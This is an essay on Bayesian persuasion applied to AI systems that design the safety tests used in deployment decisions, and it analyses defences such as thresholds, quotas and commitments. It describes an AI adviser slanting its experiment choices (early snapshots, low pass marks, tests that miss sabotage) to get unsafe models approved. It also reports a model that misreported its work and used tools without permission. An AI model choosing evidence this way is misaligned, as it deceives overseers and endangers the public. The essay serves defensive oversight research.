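# Defenses for decision-makers when an AI adviser chooses the experiments

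## How choosing the experiment gives an adviser power over the decision

Before an AI company releases a new model, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough, relying mostly on test results. AI systems now do part of this testing by writing scenarios and running them on the model. This makes them, in effect, advisers to the people who decide. An AI adviser can report every result truthfully and still steer the decision, because it helps choose which tests are run.

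Economists study this kind of influence as Bayesian persuasion. Their usual examples are prosecutors, lobbyists and car dealers, but the theory applies to AI with little change. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), for instance, models an AI system as the adviser and a human user as the decision-maker, and analyzes how well the human can still do when the AI picks the information policy that best serves its own objective.

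### Experiments, beliefs and noise

The adviser (economists write "sender") chooses the experiment. The decision-maker ("receiver") sees the experiment and its result, then decides. She does not know the state of the world, which here is whether an AI model is safe or unsafe. Her prior is the probability she gives to a state before she sees the result, and her posterior is the probability she gives to it afterwards. Suppose her prior for "safe" is 0.3, and the model passes a test that all safe models and half of all unsafe models pass. The probability of a pass is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so by Bayes' rule her posterior for "safe" is 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46.

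In this theory, an experiment is any procedure that gives each possible result with a known probability in each state. The statistician David Blackwell used this definition in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), which treats an experiment as a list of probability distributions over results, one for each state. The pass rates for safe models (100%) and unsafe models (50%) therefore describe the test above completely. The mathematics is the same whether the test is a questionnaire or a month of simulated office work.

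Garbling an experiment means adding noise to it or merging some of its results, so that it reveals less. A school garbles exact marks when it turns them into a few coarse grades, and Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that this may improve its students' job outcomes. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, compares running a test once with running it twice independently, when each run points to the true state three times in four. Ignoring the second result leaves the single test, so the single test is a garbling of the double one. Formally, an experiment can be written as a matrix Q with a row for each state and a column for each result. P is a garbling of Q if P = QM, where M holds the probabilities of relabeling each old result as each new one, and each row of M sums to 1.

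In the Blackwell order, one experiment is more informative than another if the second is a garbling of the first. One experiment is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever her prior and stakes, if and only if it is more informative in this sense. Blackwell proved this theorem for two states in 1951. Two other statisticians extended it, but only for experiments with finitely many outcomes. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.

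Most pairs of experiments can't be ranked. For example, a test for deception is better for some decisions and a test for sabotage is better for others. Even when one experiment ranks as at least as good as another, it may be no better for a particular decision. In Liang's example, someone who starts with an even prior and wants only to guess the state is right 75% of the time whether she sees one run or two. If the two runs agree, they confirm the guess she would have made from the first, and if they disagree, she is back at even odds.

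### The persuasion game

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard account of how an adviser exploits the power to choose experiments. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and initially believes there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty.

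Keep the numbers and change the setting. An AI model is safe with probability 0.3. The decision-maker gets 1 for a correct decision (deploying a safe model or holding back an unsafe one) and 0 for a wrong one, so her average payoff is her accuracy, the probability that she decides correctly. The adviser gets 1 if she deploys and 0 if she does not. Economists call this a state-independent preference, meaning that the adviser wants one decision whatever the truth is. For an AI system, "wants" need only mean that its choices of experiment lean toward deployment, perhaps because its training rewarded that. The game then has four steps:

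1. The adviser publicly picks an experiment, before it knows the state, and binds itself to it. This is commitment: binding oneself to a rule before the other side moves, and keeping to it when it becomes costly.
2. The experiment runs, and the decision-maker sees the true result.
3. She works out her posterior by Bayes' rule, knowing exactly which experiment the adviser picked and why it picked it.
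4. She takes the decision that is best given her posterior. Here that means deploying if "safe" has a probability of at least 0.5.

Whatever experiment the adviser chooses, the decision-maker's possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her prior of 0.3. Little (2023) explains in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* that if she expected the result to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this averaging requirement is the only limit on the adviser. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some experiment produces it.

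Liang illustrates the solution as ten cases sorted into two bins. For example, the cases could be ten AI models, three safe and seven unsafe, that the adviser's experiment labels "pass" or "fail." A perfect test passes only the three safe models. The adviser can weaken the test so that it also passes one unsafe model, then two, and so on.

| Unsafe models that pass (of 7) | Posterior for "safe" after a pass | Decision after a pass | Models deployed (of 10) | Accuracy |
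|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | deploy | 3 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | deploy | 4 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | deploy | 5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | deploy | 6 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.43 | hold back | 0 | 0.70 |

The adviser's best experiment passes every safe model and 3 in 7 unsafe ones. The decision-maker then deploys 60% of the time, although she knows that only 30% of models are safe. No experiment can make her deploy more often. She deploys only when her posterior probability that the model is safe is at least 0.5, and her posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, so she can hold such a posterior at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of the time.

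The decision-maker's accuracy is 0.70, because she is right about the four models that fail and half of the six that pass. With no experiment, she would hold back every model and also be right 70% of the time. Full information would raise her accuracy to 1.00, so a defense can improve it by at most 0.30.

At least on this measure, the experiment leaves the decision-maker no worse off. It never can if she updates correctly, since she could always ignore the result. But it does change which errors she makes. Out of every ten models, she now deploys three unsafe ones instead of holding back three safe ones. The running example counts these errors as equally bad, which few people in AI safety would. Someone who thinks a wrong deployment is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal deploys only if her posterior probability that the model is safe is at least 0.9. By the same arithmetic, the adviser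 can then get her to deploy at most 0.3 / 0.9 of the time, or one time in three. She is still no better off than she would be without the experiment.

The adviser has this power because the decision-maker already refuses to deploy by default. Bad news leaves her decision unchanged, so it does the adviser no harm, while good news helps the adviser once it raises her belief that the model is safe past her threshold for deploying. The adviser therefore chooses an experiment in which a fail proves the model unsafe and a pass is only just good enough to make her deploy. If her prior were above 0.5, she would deploy anyway, and this adviser would have no reason to tell her anything.

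A posterior of exactly 0.5 leaves her indifferent, and we have assumed that she then deploys. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, found that this assumption is usually harmless. It is harmless whenever each decision that is best at some belief is the only best one at some other belief, as is true here. The adviser could avoid the tie by letting through 29 of every 70 unsafe models, which would put the posterior at about 0.51, get deployment 59% of the time and leave accuracy at 0.71.

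How much an adviser's experiment reveals depends on his preferences. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who partly shares the decision-maker's goal. His ideal policy is a weighted average of the best policy and a fixed target of his own. If the best policy has more than half the weight, he commissions a study that reveals everything, and if it has less than half, he commissions none. Closer alignment doesn't always lead to more information, though, because a better-aligned adviser may need less evidence to persuade the decision-maker and may therefore choose a less informative experiment.

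### Lying, hiding results and persuasive wording

Lying, the usual worry about biased AI advisers, is a weak tool against a decision-maker who reasons well. A proof by Little shows that an adviser cannot persuade her at all if it always wants the same decision and can say anything without penalty. If some sentence worked, the adviser would say it every time, so it would carry no information.

Hiding results is also weaker than it looks, provided she knows which experiment took place. Suppose the adviser already knows whether the model is safe, and can withhold the proof but not forge it. It will always show proof of safety when it has any, so she can read silence as "unsafe." Kamenica and Gentzkow find, too, that letting the adviser conceal results in their own game changes nothing as long as its claims are checkable and she knows the experiment. (Runs that she never hears about are another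 matter.)

Applied to the running example, the three situations come out like this:

| What the adviser can do | Deployment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Say anything, with no way to check it | 0% | 0.70 |
| Withhold proof about a state it already knows, but not forge it | 30% | 1.00 |
| Choose the experiment, with truthful results | 60% | 0.70 |

The last row shows that honest reporting is not enough to protect the decision-maker. Because the results are truthful, a pass is believable, and the adviser uses that credibility to get as many unsafe models approved as it can while keeping a pass persuasive. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the adviser gains at least as much in their game as it could through any other form of communication with the same decision-maker, including any mixture of lies and silence.

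Persuasive wording also differs from choosing the experiment, because it relies on the decision-maker misreading evidence, for example by being swayed by a confident tone. The decision-maker in this theory never misreads evidence, so training her to resist rhetoric would not change the 0.70.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) tested the theory in the laboratory with human subjects, varying how firmly the adviser was bound to its plan and whether it could misreport. One treatment reproduces the prosecutor example. As predicted, firmer commitment made advisers less informative when they could conceal but not misreport, and more informative when they could misreport. The sizes of the effects did not match the theory, however. With full commitment, advisers should be equally informative under both rules, but subjects conveyed more when they could not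 misreport. The best explanation the researchers found is that some subjects acted as if they had no commitment power, and so failed to exploit it. A skilled adviser can therefore hold the decision-maker to 0.70, but a less skilled one may leave her with more.

Little argues more broadly that theories built on commitment are a poor fit for campaigns, partisan media and lobbying, where a speaker can easily depart from an announced plan. They seem to fit safety testing better. Kamenica and Gentzkow's clearest real case is the clinical trial, whose design researchers must register before they enroll anyone. A test plan written as code, with logs of what ran, can bind an AI adviser in much the same way.

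### What an AI adviser chooses in safety research

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a paper that reproduces the agent behaviors seen in a recent safety incident, divides alignment testing into two stages. Testers first identify behaviors that might lead to an incident, then build tests that bring out those behaviors. The choices made at both stages shape the result, as do the choices of which version of the model to test and what score counts as a pass.

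Suppose that four of the seven unsafe models in our group of ten deceive users in ordinary conversation. The other three behave well in conversation and sabotage only long tasks that they carry out alone. An AI adviser proposes to test all ten for deception with a large set of conversations. The three safe models pass, and so do the three that sabotage long tasks. This is the adviser's best experiment from the table, and its report contains no false statements.

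The adviser can get the same result by choosing which snapshot of a model to test. If three of the seven unsafe models pick up their fault only in the last stage of training, a test on an earlier snapshot will miss those three. The adviser can also get this result by choosing the pass mark. If the safe models all score above 80 on some test, three unsafe ones score between 60 and 80, and four score below 60, then a pass mark of 80 separates the safe models from the unsafe ones, but a pass mark of 60 lets three unsafe models through, which serves the adviser's aim. Each of these choices can also be defended on innocent grounds. Conversations take few resources to run, and testing an early snapshot saves weeks.

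The example assumes that the decision-maker knows the test misses 3 unsafe models in 7. Real testers seldom know this rate. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* reports that standard alignment tests do not measure most of the behaviors in the incident it studies, and that its testers could reproduce them only because they knew what to look for. The accuracy floor of 0.70 holds only if the decision-maker understands the experiment. If she believes that a test misses 3 unsafe models in 7 when it really misses 6, she deploys 9 models in 10 and her accuracy drops to 0.40.

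Today's AI systems differ in how much of the experiment they choose. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on automated auditing, describes Petri, a tool in which human researchers specify the hypothesis and an auditor model generates the scenarios and converses with the model under test. Anthropic has released Bloom, a tool for automated evaluations, with results for four behaviors on 16 models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised fixes for known faults such as sycophancy, and the best of them beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. But benchmarks set in advance determined whether a fix worked, so the agents had little choice over how their fixes were tested.

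An AI adviser has more room to influence the decision if developers hand over more of the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do the empirical research behind an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming against its developers. Someone has to choose the honesty tests and other experiments behind that estimate and judge how relevant each one is. The paper warns that the assessment could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything. Whether AI systems actually slant the experiments they choose is a separate, empirical question.

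A decision-maker can fix her decision rule before the adviser chooses the experiments, or set an approval standard that penalizes the adviser for weak evidence. She can choose the experiments herself or draw them at random, gather information that the adviser does not control, or limit which experiments it may run. She can also leave the design to the adviser, which may know better than she does where a model is likely to fail. Each option can be judged by how much it raises accuracy above the baseline of 0.70 and by how much research time is lost. A defense that reaches 0.85 has recovered half of the lost accuracy. Research time matters because developers use AI advisers largely to save time, and a decision-maker who repeats all of the adviser's work saves none.

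## Fixing the decision rule before the adviser chooses

In the running example, the adviser designs its test so that a pass gives a posterior of exactly 0.5, because it can predict that the decision-maker will deploy at that level. If she commits to a stricter rule before the adviser picks an experiment, the adviser has to design its test around that rule.

### Promising a higher threshold

Suppose she promises to deploy only if her posterior for "safe" reaches 0.9. The old test, which passes 3 in 7 unsafe models, now never leads to deployment. The adviser's best reply is a test that passes every safe model and as many unsafe ones as it can while keeping her posterior after a pass at 0.9. She then deploys one time in three. Her only errors are the unsafe models she deploys, which make up 0.033 of all cases, so her accuracy is 0.967. For any promised threshold t from 0.5 to 1, her accuracy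 is 1.3 − 0.3/t.

The promise works only if the adviser believes it. Suppose the adviser ignores it and runs a test that, if passed, gives a posterior of 0.8. After a pass, deploying would be right four times in five, but she has promised to refuse. If the adviser expects her to deploy anyway, it has no reason to test any harder than before.

She can also set the threshold too high. Suppose no available test can lift her posterior above 0.8, perhaps because some faults show up only in real use. If she has promised to deploy only at 0.9 or above, she never deploys, and her accuracy is 0.70. With a lower threshold and the best available test, it could have been 0.925.

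| Promised threshold | Accuracy if every test is possible | Accuracy if no test can lift the posterior above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no promise) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 0.9 | 0.967 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Setting the threshold slightly too high is worse for the decision-maker than setting it slightly too low, because she loses everything she hoped to gain rather than a little accuracy. If she thinks the ceiling is either 0.8 or 1.0, she should promise a threshold of 1.0 only if she thinks the lower ceiling has a probability of less than one in four.

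Making the promise takes no research time, but meeting it does. A pass puts the probability that a model is safe at 0.8 if the test lets through 3 in 28 unsafe models, and at 0.9 if it lets through 1 in 21. The adviser would have to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than this. That would mean trying the test on models known to be unsafe and catching every one. The adviser would need about 27 such models in the first case and about 62 in the second, which is more than most developers have.

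### Punishing the wrong experiment

A threshold rule depends only on the posterior, but the decision-maker could also let her rule depend on which experiment the adviser picked. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, work out what she should promise in that case, first when she knows the adviser well and then when she does not.

Their adviser is partially aligned, meaning that its payoff is the decision-maker's payoff plus a bias toward certain decisions. Its payoff from decision a in state ω is v(a, ω) = u(a, ω) + b(a), where u is the decision-maker's payoff and b is the bias. The bias can be of any size and can favor any decision, but it can't depend on the state. An AI model whose training rewarded answers that favored approval, whether or not approval was right, fits this description. The adviser in the running example is an extreme case whose payoff is only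 the bias.

If she knows the adviser's bias and which experiments it can run, she can get it to run the best one with a punitive rule, which economists sometimes call "shoot the agent." She names that experiment and promises to act on its result. If the adviser runs anything else, she takes the decision it likes least, whatever the result. In the running example, she would ask for the fully revealing test and hold back every model if the adviser ran a different one. The adviser complies because it can do no better by refusing, and her accuracy is 1.00.

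This rule fails if she is wrong about the adviser. If it can't run the test she named, she punishes it whatever it does, so she holds back every model and her accuracy is 0.70. She also has to know which decision the adviser dislikes. If she wrongly believes that it wants models held back, her punishment is to deploy every model, which gives an accuracy of 0.30. Bergemann and colleagues liken such rules to verification protocols that penalize an AI system for any departure from a gold standard. Users of a frontier model rarely know what it can do, so they rarely know which departures to penalize.

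### Quotas

Under a quota rule, the decision-maker fixes in advance how often to make each decision and uses the evidence only to choose which cases get which decision. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who orders every division to cut 10% of its staff and lets each manager design the evaluation that determines whom to dismiss. A manager may want a large division or a small one, but no evaluation can change its size. His only remaining reason to prefer one evaluation over another is that he also cares about the firm, so he picks the one that serves it best.

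If the decision-maker takes decision a with probability q(a) whatever the experiment, the bias adds the sum of q(a)b(a) to the adviser's payoff. That sum is the same for every experiment, so the adviser can raise its payoff only by raising the decision-maker's. She doesn't need to know how large the bias is or which decision it favors.

In the running example, a quota could require the decision-maker to deploy 30% of models. With a fully revealing test, she deploys the safe models and holds back the rest, so her accuracy is 1.00. With no evidence, she must still deploy 30% of models, but has to pick them at random. She correctly deploys a safe model 0.3 × 0.3 of the time and correctly holds back an unsafe one 0.7 × 0.7 of the time, so her accuracy is 0.58. Holding back every model would have given her 0.70.

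The quota in this theory is a probability. For a single model, the decision-maker works out how likely each result of the chosen experiment is and sets her response so that the overall probability of deployment is 0.3. If the test fully reveals whether the model is safe, she can deploy if it passes. Treating the quota as a head count, by deploying exactly three models in every ten, lowers accuracy because a batch of ten will often contain two or four safe models. If each model is safe with probability 0.3, independently of the others, accuracy under a perfect test is about 0.89 with three deployed in every ten and about 0.96 with thirty in every hundred.

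A head count is easier to apply, though. To use a threshold of 0.9, she must know how often the test misses unsafe models, which testers seldom know. With a head count, she only has to rank the models from most to least convincing and go down the list until the count is filled.

A quota is risky against the adviser in the running example, which cares only about deployment. Under a quota, every experiment brings the same amount of deployment, so the adviser has no reason to hide the truth or to reveal it. The decision-maker's accuracy can be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.00, depending on how the adviser breaks the tie. If it cared even slightly about accuracy, it would break the tie in her favor. Bergemann and colleagues find that if such an adviser breaks ties against her, her best quota is the one that suits the least informative experiment it can run. If that experiment reveals nothing, the quota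 is to deploy no models. A threshold works better here, because the adviser then has to produce strong evidence to get any deployment.

### Regret, and why a quota minimizes it

If the decision-maker knows neither the adviser's bias nor its options, she can't tailor her decision rule to them. Bergemann and colleagues judge a rule by its regret, the gap between what she achieves with it and what she could have achieved had she known both. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

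The decision-maker's regret has two parts. Decision loss is what she loses by responding badly to the best experiment available, for example by filling a quota with models that failed it. Agency loss is what she loses because the adviser sees her rule and runs a worse experiment.

When the decision-maker makes no promise, she acts on the posterior, which removes all decision loss but leaves her fully exposed to agency loss. Suppose the adviser can run a perfect test or none, and strongly prefers that models be held back. It runs no test, she holds back everything, and her regret is 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30, the whole value of the information. A quota causes some decision loss but no agency loss. Bergemann and colleagues prove that some quota is always optimal, so no compromise between the two rules can beat the best quota.

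With two decisions, the best quota balances two dangers. She may have to deploy models on poor evidence if the quota is too high, or hold back models despite good evidence for deploying them if it is too low. In the running example, the two dangers are equal at a quota of about 22.5%.

| Rule | Accuracy if the adviser can run a perfect test | Accuracy if it can run no useful test | Largest regret |
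|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the posterior | 0.70 at worst | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Never deploy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Deploy 30% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Deploy 22.5% | 0.925 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

To prove that no rule beats the best quota, suppose someone proposes a better rule. Let r be how often that rule leads to deployment when the adviser runs its least informative experiment, and consider a quota of r. No quota beats the best one in all of the best one's worst cases, so a quota of r does no better in at least one of them. Call the experiment in that case E. Now suppose the adviser can run only E or the least informative experiment. If the proposed rule also leads to deployment at rate r after E, it can do no better on E than a quota of r. If it leads to deployment at any other rate, an adviser with a strong enough bias toward r will run the least informative experiment instead, and the decision-maker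 will deploy at rate r on poorer evidence. Either way, her regret is at least as large as under the best quota.

If better evidence changes how often the decision-maker deploys, some adviser will withhold it. Asking the adviser first what it wants and which experiments it can run does not help either. Bergemann and colleagues allow for such questions, and the same quota remains optimal.

The argument holds only if the adviser's bias could point either way. If the decision-maker is sure that the adviser favors deployment, deploying more when the evidence is better gives the adviser a reason to supply better evidence, so promising a threshold is sensible. A developer that has watched its AI adviser lean toward release for a year is in this position, but one with a newly trained adviser may not be.

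The argument also looks much weaker when a wrong deployment is worse than a wrong refusal. Suppose that, compared with holding a model back, deploying a safe one gains 1 and deploying an unsafe one loses 9. Full information is again worth 0.30. The same calculation now gives a best quota of about 4%, which still leaves her largest regret at about 0.26. The best quota therefore removes only about 14% of the regret she would risk by acting on the posterior, compared with 70% when the stakes are equal. It removes less because a quota makes her deploy some models even when the evidence is worthless, and each of those deployments now has a large expected loss.

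### Where a quota guarantees nothing extra

Instead of regret, a more pessimistic decision-maker could use the max-min criterion, which ranks rules by the lowest payoff they could give her. The worst case is that the adviser has no useful experiment to run. Bergemann and colleagues find that if she has no guarantee of any evidence, the max-min quota is to always take the decision that is best under the prior. In the running example, she would hold back every model and ignore the adviser.

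This is only a weak argument for ignoring AI advisers, because acting on the posterior has the same guarantee of 0.70 and does better whenever the adviser supplies something useful. The max-min criterion doesn't reflect this advantage because it depends only on the case in which nothing useful exists. Regret includes missed opportunities, so minimizing it leads to a quota that uses the adviser.

A bias that depends on the state is a more serious problem. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of an incentive to misreport that is stronger in some states than in others. In safety research, the worrying case is an AI adviser that wants unsafe models in particular to be released, perhaps because they share its goals. A 30% quota does not neutralize this preference, because the adviser cares which models fill the quota. Its best strategy is to reveal nothing. Seven in ten of the deployed models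 are then unsafe, and the decision-maker's accuracy falls to 0.58.

If the adviser's bias can depend on the state in any way, as a malicious adviser's might, a quota is still among the best rules, but it must be the one suited to the least informative experiment. When that experiment reveals nothing, the quota is zero and the decision-maker's largest regret is 0.30, no better than if she acted on the posterior.

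She does better if she can count on some minimum of evidence. Suppose the weakest experiment the adviser can choose is a test that passes every safe model and one in seven unsafe ones. The matching quota is 40%, which guarantees an accuracy of 0.90 whatever the adviser's bias. But better evidence no longer helps her. Even with a perfect test, she would deploy 40% of models when only 30% are safe, so her accuracy would stay at 0.90.

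### Limits on how often to deploy

A quota sets a minimum as well as a maximum, and much of the loss it causes comes from forcing her to deploy. She might prefer to set only an upper limit. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, ask whether such limits help. They begin with a professor who praises two of his former students equally. When the hiring committee tells him it can interview only one, he admits that one is a bit stronger. He wanted both to get interviews, but if only one can, he wants it to be the stronger one.

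Su and colleagues' formal model has a similar adviser. It prefers any decision to be correct, though it may still prefer a wrong deployment to no deployment. The decision-maker faces a lower and an upper bound on how often she may take each decision. They prove that with two states and two decisions, tightening these bounds never makes her worse off, as long as she can still match her decision to the state when she knows it.

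In the running example, suppose that the adviser wants deployment above all but, other things equal, prefers safe models to be deployed. Under an upper limit of 40%, it gets four models in ten deployed, the three safe ones and one unsafe one, and her accuracy is 0.90. A limit of 30% raises her accuracy to 1.00. A limit of 20% violates the theorem's condition because she would have to hold back some models that she knew were safe, and her accuracy could not exceed 0.90.

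With an upper limit of 30%, she can also deploy nothing when the evidence is worthless, so her accuracy never falls below 0.70, whereas the 30% quota can leave her with 0.58. The limit is therefore better against an adviser known to favor deployment. But it doesn't protect her from an adviser that wants models held back, which can stay silent and leave her at 0.70 even when a perfect test is available. Like the quota, it is also weak against an adviser that doesn't care about accuracy. Under a 40% limit, such an adviser may as well run its old test and let her decide by coin toss which of the passing models to deploy.

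Su and colleagues' result does not extend to three states. They construct an example in which tighter bounds leave the decision-maker strictly worse off, even though the adviser still prefers correct decisions. They can restore the theorem by further restricting both sides' preferences, but they concede that many of these restrictions are strong and fit few real settings. Safety testing seldom has only two states. A model may be safe, deceptive in conversation, or harmless in conversation but prone to sabotage on long tasks, and the developer can release it, restrict it or hold it back. A developer that limits its releases in the hope of getting better evidence therefore can't assume that the limit will help.

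### Costs the decision-maker puts on herself

Instead of limiting her decisions, she could make deployment less attractive to herself, so that only strong evidence would persuade her. *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) studies this idea with a regulator who must decide whether an industry keeps its tax break. The industry's lobbyists commission a truthful report of their own design. The numbers are the same as in the running example.

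Suppose the regulator publicly promises to end the tax break, so that she would lose k in credibility by keeping it. She now keeps it only if her posterior reaches (1 + k)/2. In the deployment example, a penalty of 0.8 for deploying raises the threshold to 0.9 and accuracy to 0.967. But the decision-maker incurs the penalty every time she deploys, which is one time in three, so she loses 0.267 on average and ends up with 0.70. For every fixed penalty, this loss exactly cancels the gain from better evidence.

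Whether this counts as a failure depends on who bears the harm. A company that deploys an unsafe model suffers only some of the damage. People outside the company gain from the higher accuracy without paying the cost, so they may well want the company to face such a cost.

Small rewards for refusing work much better than penalties for deploying. If the decision-maker gains some amount each time she refuses, for instance in reputation, her average payoff rises by that full amount, whatever the penalty for deploying. This holds as long as the reward and penalty together don't exceed 1, because beyond that no evidence could persuade her to deploy. Tsakas and colleagues concentrate on penalties because it is usually easier to reduce one's own payoff than to increase it.

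Random costs do help. Suppose that after the adviser has chosen its experiment, a fair coin flip sets her cost of deployment at either 1 or 0. The adviser can run its old test, which passes 60% of models but persuades her only if the cost is 0, or a perfect test, which passes only 30% of models but persuades her either way. (At a cost of 1 she is indifferent, and we again assume that she deploys.) Both tests lead to deployment 30% of the time, and anything in between does so less often. If the adviser breaks the tie in her favor, it runs the perfect test. Her accuracy is then 1.00, and after an average cost of 0.15 she keeps 0.85.

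The best random cost is zero half of the time and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If passing a test gives a posterior of p, she then deploys with probability p. Such a test passes 0.3/p of models, so every such test leads to deployment exactly 30% of the time. The adviser again has no reason to avoid the perfect test. Her cost averages only 0.075, leaving her a payoff of 0.925.

| Self-imposed cost of deploying | Accuracy | Average cost paid | Payoff after costs |
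|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 0.967 | 0.267 | 0.70 |
| 0 or 1, by a fair coin | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0 half of the time, otherwise spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.075 | 0.925 |

A developer could try this by announcing that a random draw after testing will decide whether the release must go through an expensive outside review. The odds have to be set carefully, because if the chance of a review is 40% instead of 50%, the old test leads to deployment 36% of the time and a perfect test only 30%, so the adviser prefers the old test and the developer gains nothing. The developer also has to know what the adviser wants, and the review has to cost about as much as a correct deployment is worth, which any developer would be reluctant to accept.

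The threshold promise is cheaper than any of these costs if she can keep it. It carries a penalty too, but only for deploying below the threshold. Since the adviser responds by meeting the threshold, she never pays, and the whole 0.967 is hers. (Statistical contracts shift the cost to the adviser instead.)

### Will a developer keep its rule?

A developer that has spent heavily on a model, with rivals about to release theirs, may break any of these promises when its rule becomes inconvenient. An AI adviser that foresees this will not try to produce better evidence.

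In the running example, the decision-maker has a strong temptation to break her promise. At a posterior of p, deploying is right with probability p and holding back with probability 1 − p, so deploying when she promised not to raises her chance of being right by 2p − 1. Just below a threshold of 0.9, this gain is almost 0.8. She will keep her word only if she expects to lose at least that much by breaking it, through reputation, fines or some other penalty. A smaller penalty of 0.2 can still support a threshold of 0.6, which gives an accuracy of 0.80 and recovers a third of the accuracy she loses because the adviser chooses the experiment.

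Competition gives the decision-maker a private gain from releasing a model, whether or not it is safe. If this gain is worth 0.5, the penalty that enforces a 0.9 threshold has to be 1.3. Without a promise, she would deploy at any posterior above 0.25. Her prior that a model is safe is 0.3, so she would deploy every model untested and be right 30% of the time. Competitive pressure therefore makes a promise both harder to keep and more valuable.

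OpenAI's handling of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent test of the objection. The company scrapped a planned October release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the launch was days or weeks away and that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was also less honest about what it had and had not done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking for permission, at times using outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

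So a leading developer can hold back a finished and commercially attractive model because of test results. That refutes the strong form of the objection, that competition always wins. It is weaker evidence that developers keep rules they would rather break, because a decision-maker with no rule also holds back a model when the evidence against it is bad enough. A promise to follow a rule makes a difference only when the model looks more likely safe than not but falls short of the threshold. Jain's "didn't quite" suggests a near miss, which would put the model in that range, but her remark that the model was not reliable enough to release safely suggests a company simply acting on its judgment. OpenAI would have made the same announcement whether it had set its threshold before the tests or after seeing the results, and only a threshold set beforehand can influence which tests an adviser chooses.

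OpenAI also had less to lose than usual by holding back, because it was giving up an improvement on a product that was only a few weeks old. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The mood in the industry also favored caution. The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined calls for slower development that month. A company whose chief executive has just asked for more caution would badly damage its reputation by releasing a model that failed the company's own tests.

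An episode from August comes closer to a test of commitment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A decision-maker with a high threshold behaves this way, acting because it can't rule out a danger and not because it has found one. OpenAI also faced competitive pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the pause as coming days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI presented the pause as something it had always said it would do. It launched GPT-6 Astra the next month, so keeping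 its word seems to have delayed the launch by weeks.

Companies also have reason to publicize these cases. When a developer quietly relaxes a rule, outsiders may never hear of it, so a count of public cancellations overstates how often developers keep their rules. Even public cancellations are uncommon, and Zeff calls this one rare for a major developer.

All of these cases involve a developer holding back or slowing down, so they best support promises to follow a threshold or an upper limit, which would require the same. A quota would also require the developer to release a model it believes is unsafe whenever too few models have passed, and no company should keep such a promise. Quotas make more sense for frequent, low-stakes decisions. Bergemann and colleagues suggest approving 5% of flagged transactions, and a safety team could similarly promise to follow up three in ten of the research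 ideas that an AI adviser has screened.

A developer that doubts it will keep to its own decision rule can let an outside body penalize it for breaking the rule. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models for weeks after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity, as Holmberg (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. The government stepped in after the fact and was not enforcing a rule announced in advance. But an outside body that can delay a release could also hold a developer to a threshold the developer had published before testing began. The adviser would then have to take into account a body that gains nothing from an early launch.

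## Approval standards that make weak evidence costly to the adviser

Unlike the self-imposed costs in the previous section, which fell on the decision-maker, the cost of a drug trial falls on the company that wants to sell the drug. The company loses that money if the drug fails, so a company that privately expects failure may not apply. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, work out when a regulator can rely on this.

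In the model, the regulator (the "principal") announces a standard of evidence. The company (the "agent") knows whether its drug works, but the regulator does not. The company decides whether to pay for a trial, the trial produces a true result, and the regulator applies the standard. The company influences the outcome by choosing what to submit, and that choice can reveal what it knows.

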